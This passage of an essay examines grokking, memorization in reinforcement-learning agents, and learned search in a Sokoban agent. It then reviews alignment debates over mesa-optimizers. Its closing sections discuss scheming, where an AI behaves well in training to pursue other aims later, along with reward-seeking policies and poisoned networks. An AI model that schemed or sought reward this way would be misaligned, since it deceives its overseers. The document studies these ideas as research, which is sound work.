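Two measures based on the five key frequencies track memorization and the procedure through training. Restricted loss is computed with only those frequencies kept in the output, so it measures how well the procedure works by itself. Excluded loss is computed on the training examples with those frequencies removed. Removing them should ruin the procedure but hardly affect memorized answers, which are spread over all frequencies.

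In the first 1,400 steps, the network memorized the training set and did not use the key frequencies. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400, training and test loss stayed flat, but restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose, so the network was starting to rely on the procedure even for examples it had memorized. The sum of squared weights also fell during this period, then fell sharply from step 9,400 to 14,000, as the memorized answers disappeared and test accuracy jumped.

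Test accuracy therefore jumped well after the network had built the procedure, when what remained of the memorization stopped interfering with it on new pairs. These measures can't predict grokking, since finding the key frequencies requires the finished network.

### Why the algorithm wins

Weight decay seemed to cause the change. Without it or some other regularizer, these networks never grokked. Dropout worked in some runs, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did, perhaps because it pushes a network to use few neurons while the procedure needs many. Power and colleagues had already found that weight decay more than halved the data needed, compared with most other changes to training.

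The amount of data mattered too. These are results from Nanda and colleagues at the same weight decay, with the size of the table that would hold the training answers:

| Modulus | Share of pairs in training | Table, bits | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 4,800 | Memorized only |
| 113 | 10–20% | 8,700–17,400 | Memorized only, after 40,000 steps |
| 113 | 30–50% | 26,000–44,000 | Grokked |
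| 113 | 60% or more | 52,000 or more | Generalized at once |
| 401 | 5–10% | 70,000–139,000 | Memorized only |
| 401 | 20–30% | 278,000–417,000 | Generalized at once |

Their explanation is that the weight decay penalty for memorizing grows with every example and the penalty for the procedure does not, so at some point the procedure has the smaller penalty. With modulus 53, making weight decay five times as strong was enough to produce grokking. But the size of the table can't fully explain the switch, because networks kept much larger tables for modulus 401 than the ones they replaced with the procedure for modulus 113. One plausible reason is that the network has to learn a position on each circle for every number, so the penalty for the procedure is also larger when there are 401 numbers.

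Varma, Shah and colleagues turned the idea into a theory that makes predictions in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023). A network gives each possible answer a raw score, called a logit. Even after it gets every training example right, it can lower the loss by scaling up its logits, which makes it more confident. This usually requires larger weights, which weight decay penalizes. A circuit is a set of weights that carries out one method, and its efficiency is how large a logit it produces for a given weight norm. When two circuits both fit the training data, weight decay shifts the network toward the more efficient one.

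They simulated this with two fixed circuits that give the same correct answers in training. The generalizing circuit had a norm of 1 and the memorizing circuit a norm of 2, so the penalty on the memorizing circuit was four times as large for the same output. If the generalizing circuit also learned more slowly, the simulation grokked. When both learned at the same speed, test loss fell along with training loss. When the generalizing circuit had a norm of 4, it never grew.

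Adding examples should make memorizing less efficient without affecting the efficiency of the procedure, which implies a critical dataset size at which the two are equally efficient. To test this, Varma and colleagues trained networks on random labels so that they would only memorize. The norm these networks needed to reach a given logit rose with the number of examples, but it did not rise in networks that had learned the procedure.

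The theory also made a more surprising prediction, that grokking should run backward. The researchers trained networks on all 12,769 pairs and then continued training on a small subset of them. The subset was consistent with the algorithm, and the networks already answered all of it correctly. Yet when the subset was below a certain size, test accuracy fell to almost zero because the networks went back to memorizing. The strength of weight decay did not affect this threshold, as the theory predicts, because weight decay penalizes both circuits alike. Many other arithmetic tasks gave similar results.

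Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be able to coexist. At least six of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 examples ended with middling test accuracy. But there is no single critical size. Some networks that started with the procedure kept about 70% test accuracy on 800 to 1,000 examples, while one that started from random weights needed about 2,000 to reach that accuracy.

I would not read "efficient" as "short". Even a 1,000-bit procedure would be shorter than a table of 150 answers, yet training still favored memorization with several times that many examples. Weight decay does exert simplicity pressure, even when the network has ample room for a table, but it measures simplicity by the norm a circuit needs in a particular architecture.

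### Both at once

Nobody has decoded the memorizing circuit in these experiments. Varma and colleagues define it as what remains of the logits after subtracting the trigonometric part, and they acknowledge that this probably understates it. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) came closer to separating the memorizing circuit from the trigonometric part. They trained a simple two-layer network on half the sums modulo 97 and replaced 35% of the training answers with random ones, which the network could only memorize.

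Without regularization, the network reproduced nearly all the wrong answers and also got nearly every unseen sum right. Some of its neurons had periodic weights, as the trigonometric procedure requires, and others did not. Removing the least periodic neurons made the network reproduce fewer of the wrong answers but did not reduce its accuracy on unseen sums. Removing the most periodic neurons did the opposite.

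A plain table of this training set takes about 31,000 bits. The procedure plus a list of exceptions takes about 15,000, so the network had found a much shorter kind of solution even with no penalty on its weights. Adding weight decay turned most of the memorizing neurons into periodic ones. The network then gave the correct sum even for examples whose training label was wrong, so its accuracy was about 65% on the training set and 100% on the test set. The penalty on weights kept the network from storing the exceptions, much as Blier and Ollivier's penalty on stored bits kept a network from memorizing random digit labels.

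### Compressed size during training

Weight norm is only a stand-in for description length. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) estimated the length itself by compressing networks at each stage of training. Compressing the weight file directly revealed almost nothing, because most of the digits are random leftovers from the starting weights and training. So they first simplified the weight matrices and rounded the weights as coarsely as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, then applied an ordinary file compressor.

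For each of four operations modulo 113, the network's compressed size rose while it memorized and fell as it began to generalize. Without regularization, the compressed size stayed large and the networks never generalized. The same rise and fall appeared when the researchers allowed larger or smaller changes in the loss.

This is the most direct evidence so far that training can shorten the description of a network that already fits its data. Urdshals and colleagues found that most Pythia models kept getting more complex, but those models were trained on ordinary text, which has no single rule that makes everything else redundant. However, DeMoss and colleagues trained their main networks with an extra penalty that favors low-rank matrices, which their method compresses well. Weight decay alone also produced grokking, but it left networks less compressible.

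They explain why with a simple formula. A parameter that can range up to λ, with a precision of δ, holds

log₂(λ/δ) bits

Halving a weight's range saves one bit, and a network can still store a lot of detail in the fine digits of small weights. Even the best networks were too large, relative to the few thousand training examples, for a compression bound to guarantee anything about test error.

### Relation to double descent

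Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, argue that grokking is the same process as double descent over training time. In their model, a network learns three kinds of pattern at different speeds. The fastest are rules of thumb that generalize. Patterns learned slightly more slowly overfit, and the slowest generalize well and eventually dominate. If the rules of thumb work well, test accuracy rises, dips and rises again. If they explain very little, test accuracy stays near chance until the network learns the slowest patterns, and this delayed rise is grokking.

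Modular division has a rule of thumb like this, since 0 divided by any nonzero number is 0. Networks learned it early, and test accuracy briefly rose above chance before memorization lowered it.

The argument also predicts grokking as networks get larger, and Davies and colleagues found it. Among transformers trained on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps, the narrower ones memorized and the wider ones generalized. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) found that in both grokking and double descent, as test error keeps improving after a perfect fit to the training data, the effective number of parameters on new inputs diverges from the number on training inputs. This makes a convincing case that the two phenomena are related, but the three-pattern model assumes that the slow patterns come to dominate. It needs something like circuit efficiency to explain why.

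### Grokking without weight decay

Weight decay can't be the full explanation, because Power and colleagues didn't use any in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues call this the biggest limitation of their theory and suggest that gradient descent itself may have a similar but weaker effect.

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, found that rounding errors explain many failures to grok without regularization. Once a network fits its training data perfectly, most of each update only scales up the logits, which lowers the loss without changing any answer. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number much smaller than one ten-millionth to 1 gives exactly 1, so once the correct logit is far enough ahead, the computed loss is exactly zero and useful learning stops. When the researchers replaced the function that turns logits into probabilities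 with one that grows more slowly, networks grokked addition modulo 113 without regularization, even though their weight norm rose substantially. When they instead removed the part of each update that only scales the logits, networks generalized with no delay.

So the norm doesn't have to shrink. That refutes the simplest version of the weight-decay explanation, but not necessarily the idea that efficiency matters, because efficiency is a ratio. Even if all the weights are growing, a larger share of them could still go to the circuit that produces more output per weight.

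The delay depends on how easy it is to memorize. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead of its own separate input, training and test accuracy rose together.

In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose another account, which does not involve compression. In their account, a network first fits the data with its initial features, which makes it behave like a kernel method, and only later changes those features. They produced grokking this way in a two-layer network with plain gradient descent and no regularization. The delay depended on how fast the features could change and how well the initial ones suited the task.

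The two accounts may be compatible. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) describes two phases of training. The network first quickly reaches the solution available with its initial features, then drifts slowly toward smaller weights while still fitting the training data perfectly. Weight decay starts or speeds up this drift. But *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes a solvable model that groks without weight decay. In that model, the leftover influence of irrelevant inputs can keep test accuracy low after the network has nearly learned the right rule. One mechanism may therefore not explain every case.

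### Beyond small arithmetic tasks

Modular addition suits this study because it has one exact rule and a small table. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation depends on there being no circuits intermediate between the memorizing and generalizing ones, whereas realistic tasks use many circuits that differ in speed and efficiency. *Omnigrok* (2022) found grokking in images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and required an unusual setup. Grokking also requires limited data. A transformer that saw new five-digit sums at every step never grokked, because its test loss fell with its training loss, but one restricted to 700 examples did.

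Language models usually pass through their training text about once, so it is unclear whether they should grok. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, studied ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an open model with seven billion parameters that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. They found that the loss leveled off at different times for different groups of training texts, rather than in a single transition, and that scores on related test questions improved later. In the meantime, different texts came to use more similar routes through the subnetworks, which Li, Fan and Zhou interpret as a shift to shared, more efficient ways of storing them.

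Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, object that OLMoE's test scores came from checkpoints that had received extra fine-tuning, so the delay may not come from pretraining. They trained models of 35 to 130 million parameters and tested whether the models preferred a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one. They split the test pairs by whether the phrase that determines which sentence is grammatical had appeared word for word in the training text. For five kinds of grammatical rule, the models reached 80% accuracy on the seen phrases earlier than on the unseen ones. Most of the drop in the number of bits needed to encode the unseen phrases happened between those two points.

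That resembles grokking, but the evidence is weaker than for arithmetic. The researchers selected rules for which they could measure a significant delay, so the results don't show how common such delays are. Phrases that occur in the training text are also likely to contain more common words, which could make them easier to predict even without memorization. The researchers counted the bits needed to describe the phrases, not the model, so a lower count shows better prediction but doesn't show that the network became simpler.

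## Game-playing agents that memorize their levels

The compression argument for learned search is about policies. A policy's task is harder than that of an image classifier, which labels one picture at a time, because a policy chooses a series of actions and each action changes the situation it has to handle next.

In reinforcement learning (RL), a network called the agent plays a game many times, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. If the game has many levels, the agent can score well in training either by storing a good route through each level or by learning a rule that works on all of them. RL researchers commonly tested agents on the same levels they had trained them on, so they could miss which one an agent had done.

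### Mazes with random rewards

*A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues, 2018) adapted the random-label test to reinforcement learning. Agents moved around grid mazes, looking for objects with positive rewards and avoiding objects with negative ones. The three types of maze increased in difficulty, but all had a maximum score of 2.1. The researchers trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes and tested them on different mazes.

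The best agents reached the optimal training score in every case. On new mazes, scores rose with the number of training mazes and fell with their difficulty. Agents trained on only ten mazes did badly on new mazes of all three types.

Hubinger and colleagues had suggested that a strong enough pressure toward short descriptions could make a network trained on a single maze solve all mazes. Here, training on ten mazes did not produce a general solver. This doesn't refute the suggestion, because the routes through ten small mazes may well take fewer bits to store than a general rule. If a route has 50 moves (an illustrative figure), each in one of four directions, it takes 100 bits to store. Ten routes then take 1,000 bits, but 10,000 routes take a million.

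Zhang and colleagues measured how much the agents could memorize by flipping the sign of each object's reward with some probability. The flips were fixed for each training maze, so an agent that returned to a maze found the same rewards. When that probability is one half, an agent can't use an object's usual value to decide whether to collect it, and can score well only by memorizing.

On small training sets, agents still scored close to the optimum. On larger ones they began to fall short, especially in the hardest type of maze, and the researchers attribute this to limited capacity. Even with 10,000 of the hardest mazes and heavily randomized rewards, the agents scored well above an untrained agent, whose expected score is negative because of a penalty for running out of time. The experiment showed that these agents could memorize a great deal, although the researchers had considered that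 overfitting might be less of a problem in RL because the networks are usually smaller than image classifiers and an agent sees many different positions in each maze.

The agents probably did not store a fixed list of moves. RL researchers often try to defeat such lists by starting the agent in a random place or by sometimes making it repeat its previous action, since one wrong step can ruin a fixed list. But these measures did not reliably prevent or reveal overfitting. An agent that had memorized which objects to collect in each maze, and could reach them from wherever it was, would pass such a test and still fail on new mazes.

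### How many levels it takes

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how many levels an agent must train on before it does about as well on new levels as on those it trained on. They built CoinRun, a platform game in which a character starts on the far left and must reach a coin on the far right without touching obstacles. A program generates each level from a number and can produce a practically unlimited supply.

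Eight agents trained on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth trained on a new level in every episode (one attempt at a level). Each agent trained for 256 million steps, and the researchers repeated the experiment five times. Agents with a three-layer convolutional network overfitted substantially when trained on fewer than 4,000 levels, and the gap between training and test scores was still noticeable at 16,000. The ninth agent, which trained on about two million levels, did best on new levels.

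Since the total amount of training was fixed, agents with more levels spent less time on each:

| Training levels | Average steps per level |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2,560,000 |
| 4,000 | 64,000 |
| 16,000 | 16,000 |
| About 2 million | 128 |

An optimal agent takes between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, so the ninth agent saw most levels about once, and a remembered route is useless if its level never comes back. With N levels, a stored route helps in one episode out of N, while a rule for jumping over obstacles helps wherever there is an obstacle. More levels also make the full set of routes longer, which matters if the network is short of capacity or if training favors short descriptions. Because the total number of training steps was fixed, the experiment can't separate these two effects. Adding levels while keeping the number of training steps per level constant would separate them, because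 only the length of the full set of routes would grow.

A harder version of the game gives better evidence that agents learn something shared between levels. In CoinRun-Platforms, the agent has to explore larger levels and collect several coins while avoiding monsters. After two billion steps, agents trained on up to about 4,000 levels overfitted. But past a certain point, adding levels also raised scores on the training levels, whereas in image classification training accuracy generally falls as the training set grows. Agents that only stored a separate route for each level couldn't improve this way, since a route through one level is no help in another. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a large set of levels contains a natural curriculum, in which agents are more likely to learn skills that carry over from level to level.

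Larger networks generalized better. IMPALA-CNN, a deeper convolutional network, beat the three-layer network on new levels at every training-set size. A still deeper version with twice as many channels per layer did even better, though the gains then shrank. If agents generalized only because they had no room to store routes, larger networks should have generalized worse. The results are therefore evidence against the forum commenter's suspicion that a larger network would fall back on a table. The evidence is only modest, because the networks differed in design as well as size, and CoinRun may need quick reactions more than search.

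In tests on a set of 500 CoinRun levels, adding randomness to the agent's actions helped more than weight penalties, dropout, altered images or batch normalization. This is compatible with the maze results, because a maze with random rewards has no general rule for the agent to find, so randomness can at most make memorizing harder. CoinRun does have a general rule, and randomness can make the agent more likely to learn it. *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that variety in training also helps in tasks with continuous movement, where agents generalized better as the number of training seeds (the numbers that generate each starting situation) increased.

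### An agent that learned to plan

A rule that works on every level need not involve search. "Jump when an obstacle is close" works throughout CoinRun and requires looking only a moment ahead. Sokoban is a better game for studying search. The player pushes boxes onto marked squares and can't pull them back, so one careless push can leave the player stuck many moves later.

The strongest evidence that a policy can learn search comes from Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied DRC, an agent that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. DRC is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no model of the game for predicting the results of its moves, and it has no built-in search procedure.

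Bush and colleagues first used probes to look for plans inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a network's internal values, such as the direction in which the agent will later push a box from a particular square. As with the random-label head on an ImageNet classifier, a successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it. The researchers therefore examined how the plans formed and then changed them directly. This changed the agent's behavior, so the plans helped cause its moves.

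The plans appeared in training at the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra computation at test time, which is another sign of planning. That benefit is hard to explain with a lookup table, because a table returns its answer immediately and gains nothing from more computation.

The algorithm closely resembled a parallelized bidirectional search, which works forward from the current position and backward from the goal until the two searches meet. If every position offers two choices in either direction and the goal is 20 moves away, a forward search may have to follow about a million paths, while two searches of ten moves each follow about 2,000 in total.

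DRC's recurrent architecture makes a search procedure easier to represent. A recurrent network applies the same weights in every round and carries its internal state forward, so unlike a plain feed-forward network, it doesn't need new weights for each round of search. Running it longer then gives it more rounds of search, but it still has to learn during training what to do in each one. Studying one agent isn't enough to tell how much of its planning depended on recurrence.

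Other recurrent agents show signs of planning. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to find food and survive in procedurally generated arenas. The agents explored systematically, remembered several things about each patch of food, and showed what the researchers call implicit planning.

Hubinger and colleagues left open whether SGD could reach a search procedure by small improvements. In Sokoban, at least, gradient training did produce one. We can't tell from this result whether training favored search because it was short, because it worked on many levels, or because it earned more reward than anything else the agent tried.

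### Variety without a preference for short descriptions

*Fitness-Seekers*, a post from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, gives two reasons why training might favor a single goal that applies in every context. One is regularization or Occam's razor. The other is that training reinforces a widely applicable way of thinking in more situations. The second reason doesn't require a preference for short descriptions.

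A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how reinforcement can spread a behavior. It concerns GRPO, an RL method for language models that compares several attempts at the same task. An attempt's advantage is how far its reward lies above the average of its group, measured in standard deviations. If a behavior appears in a fraction π of attempts and has a mean advantage Ā, then each batch raises its log-weight, which controls how likely the model is to produce it, by

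Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant of the training setup. Suppose a behavior earns one standard deviation more than the alternatives. When it appears in 1% of attempts, its mean advantage is 0.99 and the gain is 0.0099κη. When it appears in half of them, the group average is higher, so its mean advantage is only 0.5, but the gain is 0.25κη, about 25 times as much. The developers found that they could predict how behaviors would change during RL more accurately by combining this advantage with how common each behavior was beforehand. The formula contains no term for description length. A long-winded strategy can spread if it is common and well rewarded, and a short one that the model never tries gets no reinforcement at all.

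*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) develops a more formal account called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. The researchers tested it on different RL setups and models.

A simple calculation shows why more varied training could favor strategies that work across environments, even if the total amount of training stays the same. Divide a total amount of training T equally among N environments, and let a general strategy carry over a share c of what it learns in each environment to every other one. In each environment, it then gets the benefit of

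(T/N) × (1 + c(N − 1))

A local strategy, which carries nothing over between environments, gets only T/N. If c is 0.1, the local and general strategies get the same amount with one environment, but with 100 environments the local strategy gets 1% of the total and the general one gets 10.9%. As N grows, the local strategy's share approaches zero and the general strategy's approaches c. This resembles Hubinger and colleagues' other argument for search, which is about tasks with many variants.

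*Physics of RL*, a separate post with its own toy model, examines this kind of competition in more detail. It contrasts reward-seeking, in which a language model reasons about how to get a high reward and acts on that reasoning, with local skills that earn reward without such reasoning. At the extreme, these skills could be a lookup table of good actions for every training environment.

The model makes several assumptions:

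- Every attempt is either reward-seeking or not.
- Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score.
- The model improves faster at whichever approach it uses more.
- Progress in one approach doesn't help the other.
- Training covers all environments in parallel, and lessons from one carry over to others.

Under these assumptions, adding environments has the same effect as making both approaches faster to learn in a single environment. If reward-seeking is more skilled on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do, it eventually prevails over them. This takes more environments when the model initially reasons about reward less often. On a plot with logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is nearly a straight line.

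The post calls some of these assumptions unrealistic, and the result depends heavily on how well each approach transfers. If local skills transferred better, variety could favor them instead. A commenter proposed adding a penalty for every skill the network maintains. This would give a general strategy a further advantage, because it could replace many local skills. It would also reintroduce something like a preference for simplicity, which the original model doesn't include.

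Variety in training and a preference for short descriptions therefore lead to different predictions. Only a preference for short descriptions could favor a general maze solver when there is just one maze to train on. Variety could favor a general strategy even when it takes more bits to describe than all the local rules it replaces. Reasoning about rewards might be such a strategy.

There is also some evidence that policies grow more complex as they improve. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the local learning coefficient, the complexity measure that Urdshals and colleagues applied to language models, to RL. The theory predicts that training should move from simple policies with high regret (the shortfall from the best achievable reward) to complex ones with low regret. In a small grid world, regret fell in sudden steps while the coefficient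 rose, so the agent started with simple policies and moved to more complex ones that earned more.

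## What alignment researchers have inferred about learned search

In December 2019, Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, argued that double descent strengthens the case for learned search. In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that the success of overparameterized networks on new data undermines a popular way of predicting what goals AI systems will have. Both arguments appeared as forum posts, and other researchers challenged them in the comments.

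### From double descent to mesa-optimizers

*Understanding “Deep Double Descent”* (Hubinger, 2019) builds on a suggestion by Belkin and colleagues that larger classes of functions contain simpler ones that fit the data. At the interpolation threshold, SGD may have only one realistic way to fit every example, so its inductive bias makes no difference. Well past the threshold, many networks fit the data, and the bias determines which of them SGD reaches.

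Hubinger's follow-up, *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), turns this into an argument about mesa-optimizers:

1. Among networks with zero training error, larger ones generalize better than smaller ones.
2. They all fit the training data equally well, so the difference must come from SGD's inductive biases.
3. Those biases are roughly a preference for simplicity.
4. Larger networks with zero training error are therefore simpler than smaller ones.
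5. Mesa-optimizers are simple, compressed policies, so the pressure toward them doesn't disappear as networks grow.

Hubinger was answering people who expected inductive bias to stop mattering at scale. They relied on the fact that in Bayesian reasoning, the prior (how probable each hypothesis is at the start) hardly matters once there is enough data. Suppose hypothesis A starts out 1,000 times as probable as B, but B gives each example twice the probability that A does. After 10 examples they are about even, and after 20, B is about 1,000 times as probable. But if both hypotheses predict every label correctly and with certainty, A stays 1,000 times as probable no matter how much data there is. Networks past the interpolation threshold are in roughly this position.

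One commenter pointed out that the Bayesian fact is about adding data to a model of fixed size, while the second descent comes from enlarging the model while keeping the data fixed. In practice, developers increase both. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher, expected powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters for their data, and noted that even the largest GPT-2 model underfitted its text. Storage estimates for language models also support his expectation.

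Hubinger limits the claim to networks with zero training error and a fixed dataset. He accepts that larger networks can be more complex than smaller ones before they reach zero training error. When a commenter asked whether a person's idea of a dog should then be simpler than an image classifier's, Hubinger answered that a brain learns from far more data and probably ends up with the more complicated model. The argument therefore doesn't directly cover a language model that never comes close to fitting its whole training set. Hubinger adds that inductive bias also matters when training is short, because the data have had little influence.

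### Why the larger networks do better

The first commenter to object said that double descent appears only when training continues far longer than necessary, and that larger networks always perform better if training stops when performance on held-out data stops improving. Hubinger agreed that early stopping would remove the peak, but thought it more important that larger networks have better inductive biases. The commenter replied that greater capacity and better biases probably both contribute at every size, with no sharp switch between them.

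This matters more for the second step than for the first. Larger networks still tend to perform better with early stopping, but they no longer have the same training error as smaller ones. Some of their advantage may come from fitting the data better, so the comparison doesn't isolate inductive bias.

Shah asked why the bias doesn't help at the threshold, since whatever favors better networks acts throughout training. Hubinger answered that fitting the data comes first in training, that biases mainly affect which network is selected among those that fit equally well, and that there are few such networks at the threshold. Shah objected that a weight penalty is part of the loss from the start, while another commenter noted that double descent appears without any such penalty. The earlier linear example shows how Hubinger's answer can work, since a bias toward small weights has no effect when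 only one solution fits. Shah accepted this kind of explanation for model size and dataset size but doubted that it covers double descent over training time.

The third step has the least support. Nakkiran and colleagues write that SGD's implicit bias leads it to good models "for reasons we don't yet understand". Hubinger also calls the nature of these biases the most important open question and mentions two candidates. One is that SGD settles in wide, flat regions of low loss. The other is Frankle and Carbin's lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large network is likely to contain small subnetworks that start out close to a good solution. If so, Hubinger guesses, a large network can rely on those subnetworks without using the rest, whereas a network at the threshold needs all its capacity. The lottery ticket hypothesis fits a preference for short descriptions better, since under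 that hypothesis training uses only part of the network.

In a footnote to the second post, Hubinger reasons that if Occam's razor is the right prior, then of two hypotheses that fit equally well, the one that generalizes better must be simpler. This supports the fourth step, but it makes "simpler" mean little more than "generalizes better". In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith warns against a similar move, which he calls trivial simplicity, where "simple" just means "probable at the start". A network can be simple in that sense without having a short description, and the fifth step requires a short description.

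Hubinger doubts that larger networks have lower Kolmogorov complexity as they stand, because their weights contain so much noise, but he suspects that they would if one could count only their "essential complexity". When some labels are random, making a network larger can't shorten the list of exceptions it has to memorize. The larger network's general rule might still be shorter, but a better test score doesn't establish that.

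In 2024 Hubinger suggested that a larger network can represent algorithms that need more computation, so a preference for fast algorithms matters less and a preference for short ones matters more. If so, increasing network size would favor search in particular, since search is short to describe but slow to run. Adding depth would give a network more sequential steps, but the main double descent experiments varied width, which lets a network do more in parallel without adding steps.

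### Smooth functions and unrolled loops

Another commenter on *Inductive biases stick around* recommended avoiding the word "simple", because machine learning researchers use it for both smoothness and short description length. Penalizing large weights makes a function smoother without shortening its description, whereas rounding the weights only shortens the description. If SGD favors smooth functions, there is no clear reason to expect it to find mesa-optimizers.

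Even a general link between smoothness and compressibility would not show that SGD is likely to find mesa-optimizers. Mesa-optimizers and the functions SGD finds might both be compressible without overlapping. The commenter compared them to cats and dogs, which are all mammals, though seeing a cat is no reason to expect a dog.

The commenter also distinguished a network that is compressible from one that has been compressed. An optimizer does well because it replaces many special routines with one general method. A network that keeps the special routines may still compute a function with a short description, but it has no general method to apply in a new situation. The commenter expected advanced AI to need a preference for short descriptions eventually, because removing redundancy is so useful, but was not convinced that SGD has one.

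Another comment challenged the idea that search is compact inside a network at all, because, as noted earlier, a plain feed-forward network needs separate weights for every round of a loop. If one round took a million weights, for example, 20 rounds would take 20 million, whereas a recurrent network could reuse the same million. Training must also form the 20 copies separately, because gradient descent cannot copy a routine from one part of the network to another.

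Transformers apply the same weights to every token, but in parallel. Within a single pass, a layer's output can't go back through that layer, so a search with many sequential rounds still needs many layers. A language model that writes out its reasoning does have a loop, because each token it produces becomes input for the next, and part of the search then takes place in the written text.

This objection is strong for feed-forward networks but weak for recurrent ones such as the Sokoban agent. It also shows that the simplicity of search depends on the architecture, because the same procedure needs 20 times as many weights in one architecture as in another.

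### Whether a larger network would stop searching

Shah also commented on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, doubting that a larger network would keep using tree search. He thought that a network with enough capacity and training could play chess well using a very large bundle of heuristics.

Hubinger and Shah also discussed AlphaZero, a chess and Go program that combines a trained network with a tree search written by its programmers. Hubinger estimated that the network without the added search played at about International Master level, which is very good but not superhuman. He suspected that the network already did some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. In his view, heuristics can achieve a lot in a varied environment, but adding optimization improves on them. Shah maintained that heuristics could reach any level of performance, even if adding a search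 written by programmers would improve them further.

Another commenter invented a game to refute this. The game starts with an empty string. On each turn a player adds A or B, and a cryptographic hash function then scrambles the string. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit is 1. Hash functions are built to have no usable patterns, so rules of thumb should be useless and a player has to try out moves. Shah conceded the point and limited his claim to "realistic" tasks, a term he said he couldn't yet define.

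As first stated, the game is a poor example, because players can reach only 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 positions before the last move, and a table with one bit for each would play perfectly. The commenter also proposed a one-player version that starts from a random string. If that string has 256 bits, there are about 10⁷⁷ starting positions, too many for any table. A larger network can therefore replace search only where there are few enough situations to store in a table or where the situations have regularities that heuristics can use. Chess has far too many positions for a table but plenty of regularities, so the game doesn't show what would happen in chess.

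A commenter described watching a child play logic puzzles, at first by trial and error with backtracking. She gradually came to recognize solutions earlier, sometimes at once, but returned to trial and error when the puzzles changed. This suggests that heuristics replace search on familiar problems, while search remains useful on new ones. If networks are similar, the answer to Shah's question depends on both the size of the network and how varied its training is.

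The CoinRun and Sokoban experiments don't settle this, because CoinRun may not need search and the Sokoban study examined only one agent. A direct test would train larger and larger agents on the same Sokoban levels and check whether each agent's internal plans still cause its moves.

Another of Shah's doubts about mesa-optimizers was that networks might acquire broad abilities without a separate objective that those abilities serve, much as people have no single goal and change their minds about what they want. Even clear evidence that training favors general methods over lookup tables would not show that those methods have a fixed objective.

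### If counting worked, networks would overfit

Carlsmith examines a related argument for expecting scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. The argument is based on counting possible outcomes. A well-behaved AI that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, whereas almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to scheme. According to the argument, training will probably produce a schemer because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers.

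*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to memorization. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to generalize, but an overfitted network can do almost anything on unseen inputs. By this reasoning, SGD should produce networks that overfit, because there are more ways to overfit than to generalize.

Their example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained on 992 addition problems with four-digit numbers. With 100 million pairs and 19,999 possible sums, about 10^430,096,561 functions agree with all the training problems. Belrose and Pope report that standard high-precision software can't compute the share of these functions that get more than half of the other problems right. An approximation is possible, though. With N unseen problems, the share is roughly

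2ᴺ / 19,999^(N/2)

because there are at most 2ᴺ ways to choose which problems come out right, and each of the N/2 correct answers has one chance in 19,999. For N = 99,999,008, that is about one in 10 to the power of 185 million. Yet the trained network does generalize.

If the counting argument were right, larger networks should also generalize worse, since they can express more functions. Wider networks usually generalize better, and Belrose and Pope add that they never generalize worse if the step size and starting weights are scaled to suit the width. One cannot defend the argument by supposing that networks are incapable of generalizing badly, because experimenters can train poisoned networks that fit the training data and fail on everything else.

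This refutes the assumption that SGD is equally likely to produce any function that fits, as the contrast between random and real labels had already done. Belrose and Pope go further and reject altogether the principle of indifference, which gives every possible outcome the same probability when there is no reason to favor one. They object that its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. For example, one could apply it to a die's six faces or to every angle at which the die could come to rest, but a die almost never stands on a corner.

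*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) makes the same point with Bertrand's paradox. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? There are at least three ways to draw it at random:

| What is chosen at random | Chance that the chord is longer |
|---|---|
| Two endpoints on the circle | 1/3 |
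| A point along a radius, with the chord at a right angle to it | 1/2 |
| The chord's midpoint, anywhere inside the circle | 1/4 |

Each method spreads the probability evenly over something, so a "random" chord has no definite meaning until someone specifies how it is produced. The post's author is less dismissive of counting than Belrose and Pope are, and thinks it gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the further the count is from how developers train AI systems.

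### Counting programs instead of functions

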